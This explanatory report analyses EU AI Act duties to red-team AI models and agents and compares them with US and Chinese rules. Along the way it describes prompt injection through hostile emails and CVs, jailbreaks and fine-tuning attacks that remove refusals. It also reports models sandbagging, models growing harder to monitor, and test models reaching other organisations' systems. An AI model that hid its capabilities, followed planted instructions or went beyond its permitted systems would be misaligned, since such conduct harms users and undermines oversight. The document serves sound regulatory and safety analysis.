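The company can publish all of this without revealing the text of any attack. If it reported only the overall rate of 0.6 per cent, readers could not tell that all the successes came from three emails, or that the other 37 had failed 50 times each.

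## What must providers of systemic-risk models test under EU law?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls "providers", to attack those models, document the attacks and reduce the risks they find. The company behind the email assistant could choose whether to hire a red team, but the developer of the model it rents may not have that choice. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The duties apply to the model, and it is less clear how far they extend to agents built on it.

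### How a model comes to pose "systemic risk"

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the models.

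Under Article 51, a model can enter this class in two ways, usually through the amount of computation used to train it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A machine doing a billion billion calculations a second would need almost four months to do that many. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model is an exception.

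The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a panel of outside experts can prompt this by sending the Commission an alert, which needs a simple majority of the panel. The criteria include the model's size, the size of its training dataset and its number of registered users.

The threshold may soon cover too many models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the EU's safety code for these models as *Safety & Security Chapter*, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power and give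 providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

Training compute is also a poor guide to how easily someone can hijack a model. In Gray Swan's competitions, robustness depended more on how the developer trained the model than on how capable it was. The compute threshold is meant to identify models that could do great harm, but these may not be the models most likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

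### The four duties in Article 55

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the binding text. Besides the duties of every general-purpose model provider, a provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- (a) evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- (c) track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures
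- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Duty (b), the broadest, covers risks from a model's development, release and use, so it applies before launch. Duty (c) requires reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The reports are due "without undue delay", with no set number of days. Duty (d) concerns protection against threats such as theft of the model. A conventional red team could test that protection by trying to break into the provider's network, but Article 55 does not require such a test.

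### What "adversarial testing" commits a provider to

Point (a) requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

Providers of systemic-risk models must conduct adversarial testing, document it, and do it with the aim of fixing any faults they find. Running only ordinary benchmarks does not meet this requirement, however good the scores.

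The stated aim narrows the duty considerably. A hostile email that hides one user's deadline notice causes real harm, but the harm isn't systemic, so a provider could probably satisfy point (a) without testing for that attack. It would be harder to justify not testing for a weakness that let attackers hijack millions of agents at once.

Article 55 does not define adversarial testing or state who should do it, how many attempts they should make or what access they need. It sets no acceptable failure rate and does not require the provider to publish the results. Point (a) requires methods that reflect the state of the art, which makes it stricter than the undefined red-teaming rules that worried CSET, but two providers could still run very different tests and both claim to have complied.

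The requirements that methods be standardised and state of the art can also conflict. Standard attacks make results easier to compare, but they soon go out of date, as the US AI Safety Institute found with AgentDojo's attacks. A sensible protocol would therefore standardise the scoring and the attacker's budget and access, but allow the attacks to change.

### The voluntary Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out one way to comply with Article 55. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, with comments from providers, civil society and other specialists.

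The duties apply whether or not a provider signs the Code. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A harmonised standard would offer more protection than the Code, because the law presumes that a provider following the standard complies with the duties the standard covers.

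Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks. Hijacking through planted text is not on the list of risks, but the chapter names access to tools and vulnerability to guardrail removal as possible sources of risk.

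Signatories must carry out the full assessment before a model goes on the market. During development, they also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests need not meet the standards below.

The chapter lists red teaming as one possible method alongside benchmarks, simulations and "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Whichever methods they use, signatories must do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

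### What counts as a rigorous test?

The chapter requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into three qualities:

| Quality | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test | Large enough samples, statistical power, control of other variables, and no test questions in the training data |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of the test environment, its variety and its differences from real use |
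| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions | Independent repetition, peer review, or secure release of data and code to the AI Office |

These requirements address several criticisms of attack success rates. For example, the suggestions for internal validity include changing one part of a test at a time and inspecting the full record of what a model did. A tester who read that record could catch a model that made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request.

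But the evidence in the table is illustrative, so the chapter sets no minimum sample size. Kaur calculates that detecting a small change in a low failure rate takes thousands of prompts, but a provider that used a few hundred could argue that it did not need that precision. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the sample was large enough to support the provider's conclusion.

### Drawing out a model's full abilities

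A dangerous model can look harmless if the testers use it badly. It may also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The chapter therefore requires "model elicitation", technical work to bring out a model's full capabilities. Testers might give the model more computing time, better prompts, extra training or a better harness.

Providers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario they are studying. For example, testing for misuse by a well-funded criminal group would require more than a few afternoons of typing prompts into a chat window.

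The tests must also match the model's expected use, including equivalent tools and harnesses. A signatory has to consider products it is planning, and known products built on similar models if it cannot rule out a similar use. A provider that sells its own coding agent therefore can't test only the bare model. Lee and colleagues found that an agent may comply with many harmful requests that its model refuses when tested alone. However, no provider can know every harness its customers will build, so the tests may not include anything like a small company's email assistant.

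The chapter suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most combinations of risk and method. Signatories must provide the teams with adequate computing power and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, the teams should also have access to the model's internal activity and written reasoning, and to a version with few or no safeguards.

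### Testing the safeguards

A provider may argue that although its model could help with a cyberattack, its filters and refusal training prevent this. The chapter requires the provider to test those safeguards, and the more its case for release depends on them, the more thorough the testing must be. Testing must include attacks such as jailbreaks and "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals.

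Testers must consider whether a safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to weaken later. For example, a filter that stopped every known jailbreak last year might work as planned but still be likely to weaken.

The chapter requires state-of-the-art techniques, which it defines as those at the forefront of research, beyond what most providers already do. It doesn't name adaptive attacks, but a provider would struggle to justify a test that used only fixed attacks, because of this requirement.

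The provider decides how much risk is acceptable. It sets measurable levels of capability, adds a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. The chapter contains no common limit, such as a maximum attack success rate. A provider could therefore run excellent tests and still choose a lenient limit, though it would have to justify that choice to the AI Office.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

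Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate the model. An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and is free to reach its own conclusions. The chapter doesn't specify how much paid work for one provider would amount to dependence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the subject.

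Under one of two exceptions, a provider may proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A provider can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed the full assessment. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no more than trivially higher on relevant capability benchmarks. The provider must also know of no difference in the new model's behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

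This saves providers from repeating the same evaluation for every minor model. Its weak point is the word "known", because a provider that runs only lightweight capability benchmarks, and no attacks, would not find out that a less capable model is easier to manipulate than its predecessor.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data. Signatories normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days.

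This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but appears to protect only evaluators the provider selected under its published criteria. A researcher who tests a product from an ordinary account may therefore not be protected.

### Records and incident reports

By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable and includes all the evaluation results needed to understand those risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation used for each. The provider also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why there were none. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one first. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

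For each evaluation in the report, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. From five samples, the AI Office can see what a test looked like, but not how often the model failed. If a model fails in 0.5 per cent of runs, five random samples have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including a failure. The provider must therefore also supply any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a much larger sample.

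Signatories keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. The chapter requires them to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

For serious incidents, the chapter turns the Act's "undue delay" into deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
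|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

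The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a provider that monitors poorly may find out late and still meet the deadline. The chapter partly addresses this by requiring providers to look for incidents, for example in media reports and incident databases.

The table separates what Article 55 requires of everyone from what signatories promise:

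| Subject | Article 55 (binding) | Code (signatories) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Compulsory, with documentation | Adds standards for rigour, staffing and attacks on safeguards |
| Tools and harness | Not mentioned | Tests must match the expected use |
| Outside evaluators | Not mentioned | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Acceptable risk | No numerical limit | The provider sets and justifies its own limits |
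| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days |

### What the AI Office can do

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million.

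A fine would normally come late in the process. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the earlier steps. The Commission can ask a company for information and, if it does not reply, send a further request, which it can be fined for ignoring. The Commission can also evaluate the model or ask the provider to take particular measures.

A July 2026 regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out how such an evaluation works. The Commission may demand access to the model through an ordinary programming interface, as well as access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the machines that run it. The Commission's access can match or exceed that of the provider's employees. It may appoint outside experts after checking whether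 they have had contracts with any provider during at least the previous twelve months.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the AI Office expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

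Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the questions covered how providers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included developers of the most advanced models. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

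In October, the AI Office turned to the summer's test incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report. In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

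The Commission may next open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

Because the incidents happened during testing, lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks that stem from development. The two passages are consistent if a provider must assess the risks of developing a model that it later releases, but then it is unclear what duty applies to a model that is never released. The exemption would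 also be harder to claim for a test of a model already on the market.

### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of inspectors

This testing can be expensive, because for each systemic risk the Code calls for specialists, computing power, weeks of work and usually a second evaluation by outsiders. But it also says that testing should be proportionate to the risk, that providers need not repeat assessments that are still valid, and that smaller companies may write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

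Confidentiality is a more difficult problem. A useful test may require the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, which is also the version a criminal would most want. Evaluators and the Commission must protect trade secrets, and a provider can submit reasoned objections if it thinks an expert fails the legal criteria. But where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it, the July regulation lets the Commission order a provider to switch off logging that would trace the Commission's access. This stops the provider from learning the test questions but makes a leak harder to trace.

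Critics have the opposite worry, that the AI Office is too weak to check what it receives. Before its enforcement powers began, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in that unit and 200 on the Act as a whole. They also urged the Commission to pay more and hire faster, as the UK AI Security Institute had done.

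Uuk summarises an open letter with a related complaint, signed by three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, among others. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help the AI Office. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. Mätzler adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

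These resources may be enough to read reports, question weak methods and repeat a few important tests. Building a new test for every model would require more, given how much specialist work went into Chen and colleagues' platform for attacking agents.

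## Do legal testing duties reach applications and agents?

EU law requires a model's provider to adversarially test the model. Many agent failures arise outside the model, in a harness that one company wrote and that uses an access token from a second company to read a third company's mail. If a stranger's email makes the agent mark a deadline notice as read, the weak point may be a permission that the model's provider has never seen. Whether the law requires anyone to test that permission depends on who built the agent and what its users do with it.

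### No separate category for agents

The AI Act does not define "agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions are enough to cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and because it usually has an interface, it also counts as an "AI system", the Act's nearest equivalent to an application. The rules for both models and systems therefore apply.

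The rules for systems depend on what the system is for. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and requires chatbots and some other systems to disclose that they are AI. It places no obligations on the remaining, minimal-risk systems, according to the European Commission's FAQ. While preparing the law, the Commission estimated that these would make up 85 per cent of all AI systems.

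The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. In April 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said agents are covered "mainly" by the rules for general-purpose AI systems, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that her answer left people asking whether every agent qualifies as a system. An email assistant with a chat window and a mailbox almost certainly qualifies.

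### Who owes what?

*KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, from the German digital law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, explains the two main roles. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. A company that builds an agent only for its own staff is both.

#### A laboratory that sells its own agent

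Suppose a laboratory builds an email agent on its own systemic-risk model. Because it is the provider of both, Article 55 requires it to test the model adversarially. If it follows the Code of Practice, it must also test the model with tools like those in the products it plans. This comes close to testing the finished agent, but the duty covers only systemic risks.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a model from the same corporate group, so one regulator supervises both the model and the system. There are exceptions for some sectors that have their own supervisors.

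#### A company that builds on a rented model

The company behind the email assistant provides a system but not a model, so Article 55 of the AI Act does not apply to it. An assistant that summarises office mail is also unlikely to be high-risk. The company may have to make sure that people who deal with the assistant know it is an AI, but the Act does not require it to test the assistant with hostile emails.

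The model's provider cannot fill this gap, because it doesn't know what this company lets the assistant do without asking.

#### A hospital that uses the assistant

Under the AI Act, a hospital that buys the assistant for ordinary office email is a deployer and is not required to red-team it.

The hospital's position changes if its personnel department starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under *Article 25*, as reproduced by the European Commission, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The hospital would then be responsible for how the assistant responds when an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, even though the hospital did not build it.

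The original provider must help the new provider. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes, where relevant, describing known failure modes and giving technical access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious sellers will probably put that statement in every contract, and a hospital that ignored it would take on the new provider's duties with no right to technical access.

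The table summarises the four positions:

| Organisation | Role | Does the AI Act require adversarial testing? | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory selling its own agent | Provider of model and system | Yes, of the model, for systemic risks | AI Office |
| Company selling the email assistant | Provider of a system | No | National authority |
| Hospital using it for office mail | Deployer | No | National authority |
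| Hospital using it to rank applicants | Provider of a high-risk system | Not by name, but the system must resist attacks | National authority |

Suppliers of tools have duties too, but only when their tool goes into a high-risk system. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies components or services for such a system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If the hospital's applicant-ranking assistant used a commercial MCP server, the hospital could insist on such an agreement. Tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the duty probably doesn't cover many of the public MCP servers in which Ananto and colleagues found bugs.

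### How autonomy and tools enter the assessment of a model

A model's ability to work as an agent can affect whether it is classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission may designate a model that falls below the computing threshold, and its criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says these criteria can be decisive, so a fairly small model that works well as an agent could come under Article 55.

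The other way is through the risk assessment. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists possible sources of systemic risk for providers to consider. These include a model's ability to operate autonomously, plan over long periods and use tools, as well as the level of human oversight and the model's interactions with other AI systems.

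The chapter applies to providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems". Under the same recital, providers should also take into account, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software that will surround the model. A provider therefore has to think about agents, but a company that only builds an agent has no duties under the chapter.

It is unclear how far a provider must go in anticipating uses of its model. An email agent is an obvious use for a leading model, but one connected to a particular hospital's personnel files and a currency converter written by a stranger is much harder to foresee. The danger may come from that combination of tools.

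### What Article 15 requires of high-risk systems

The closest thing to a security standard for agents is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text:

- Accuracy. The provider must state the system's level of accuracy, and how it measured this, in the instructions for use.
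- Robustness. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
- Cybersecurity. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes cybersecurity problems, which an attacker causes, from robustness problems, which arise naturally, for example because real data differs from the data used in development. The hospital's assistant has a robustness problem if it overlooks a good applicant because her CV has an unusual layout, and a cybersecurity problem if it favors a weak applicant because his CV contains a hidden instruction.

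Article 15 does not mention red teaming or prompt injection. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, but does not explicitly require the tests to include attacks. Still, a provider would struggle to show that an agent resists outside attacks if nobody had tried to hijack it. The law does not specify how hard testers must try or what failure rate is acceptable.

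Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A hospital comparing two high-risk assistants should therefore learn something about how well each resists attack. But Article 15 sets no standard way to measure how often a hidden instruction could change a ranking, so the two providers' statements may not be comparable.

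The Omnibus also treats a system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, as meeting those of Article 15 where the two overlap. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but inspectors should not accept a conventional software review as proof that a model ignores commands in a CV.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates:

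| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Software that sorts job applications | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products regulated under Annex I | AI in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |

The examples come from the European Commission's *AI Act*. Article 25 is also delayed, so the hospital can't yet use it to demand access for testing. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in November 2026, according to Digitalisierung & Recht.

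A system already on the market when the rules begin may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly.

This works reasonably well for a machine that stays the same for ten years. Developers of agents may replace the model several times a year and add tools in between, and the recital does not specify whether either counts as a significant change. If a new model counts, most agents will lose the exemption quickly. A provider might then keep an old model to avoid the new duties, even though newer models often resist prompt injection better.

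### Is existing law enough for agents?

The Commission says it already has the powers it needs. Soares reports that in September, after several companies' models had reached real systems during tests, a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, agreed that the legal powers exist but wanted more staff and political support for the AI Office. A general definition also has practical advantages, because the word "agent" covers everything from a mail summariser to a team of coding programs, and a legal definition of it might soon be out of date.

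Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. They point out that only model providers have to address misuse, while agent providers face general cybersecurity requirements. They also say that the attacks named in Article 15, such as poisoned training data, reflect older threats and do not include instructions hidden in content that an agent reads.

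Their point about the list seems overstated. Article 15 introduces its examples with "shall include, where appropriate", so the list is open. The list also includes inputs designed to make a model err, which could easily describe a CV with a hidden command. Even when the harness mislabels the text and the model behaves correctly, as in the attacks by He, Chen and colleagues, an outsider has altered the system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability.

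Their other criticisms are harder to answer. Measuring accuracy requires a correct output to compare against, which open-ended tasks often lack. The Act's rules on human oversight depend on someone being able to stop the system in time, but a sent email or a completed payment may be impossible to undo. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards that explicitly cover agents, and guidance from the AI Office on how much a model's provider must foresee. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) goes further, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

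The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Commission is right that the law covers agents. But the email assistant can be covered by the Act and still carry no testing duty, because the Act assigns duties by purpose, and summarising mail is harmless. The danger comes from the assistant's permissions, which do not affect its classification. An agent that can read private mail, take in text from strangers and send messages has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta but can still be classified as minimal-risk.

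*AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that providers must also comply with other EU laws, and some of these do apply to the email assistant. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it in proportion to the risk and, where appropriate, to test those protections regularly. A mailbox is full of personal data, so a regulator investigating a leak could reasonably ask the hospital and its supplier whether anyone had tested the assistant for ways to steal messages. This may be the most useful testing duty for ordinary agents, although it doesn't mention AI and would probably not cover an attack that only made someone miss a deadline.

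The Omnibus shows that legislators can write a duty for applications. From December 2026, it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies even to a system meant for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention, so a provider of an image generator can hardly comply without trying to circumvent them. The recitals expressly mention red teaming as a way to check compliance. No equivalent rule covers agents that strangers can foreseeably hijack.

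### Do other countries require attacks?

The American state laws mainly require large developers to disclose what they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Developers must describe their approach to using outside evaluators, but the law does not require adversarial testing. It does penalise developers who fail to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises in its framework to red-team its models must do so.

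New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits. An audit does not necessarily include red teaming, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures without attacking its systems.

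All three laws concern developers of frontier models, so they don't cover a small company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model. A hidden deadline notice is also far less serious than the catastrophes SB 53 addresses, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

US federal guidance suits the email assistant much better than the state laws do, but it is voluntary. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) recommends red teaming for prompt injection and is meant for organisations that build or use AI products as well as for model developers. CAISI has shown evaluators how to test agents for hijacking with repeated and adaptive attacks.

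China comes closer to a compulsory test of the finished product. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, sets out what such a service should achieve. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Article 55 has no such numerical pass mark. But the Chinese test uses questions prepared in advance, so it resembles a benchmark more than an adaptive attack. It also checks only what a service writes, so it would not detect a wrong tool call. The measures exclude tools that a company uses only internally.

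China's cyberspace regulator has since issued rules specifically for intelligent agents, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026). The EU has kept agents within its general categories.

| Rules | Who they apply to | Main requirement | Is adversarial testing compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Yes |
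| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Resistance to attack | Not by name |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure and incident reports | Only if the developer's own framework promises it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Disclosure and incident reports | Not the law's main tool |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Independent audits from 2028 | Not the law's main tool |
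| NIST and CAISI guidance | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Recommended tests | No |
| China, 2023 interim measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment | Mainly tests with prepared questions |
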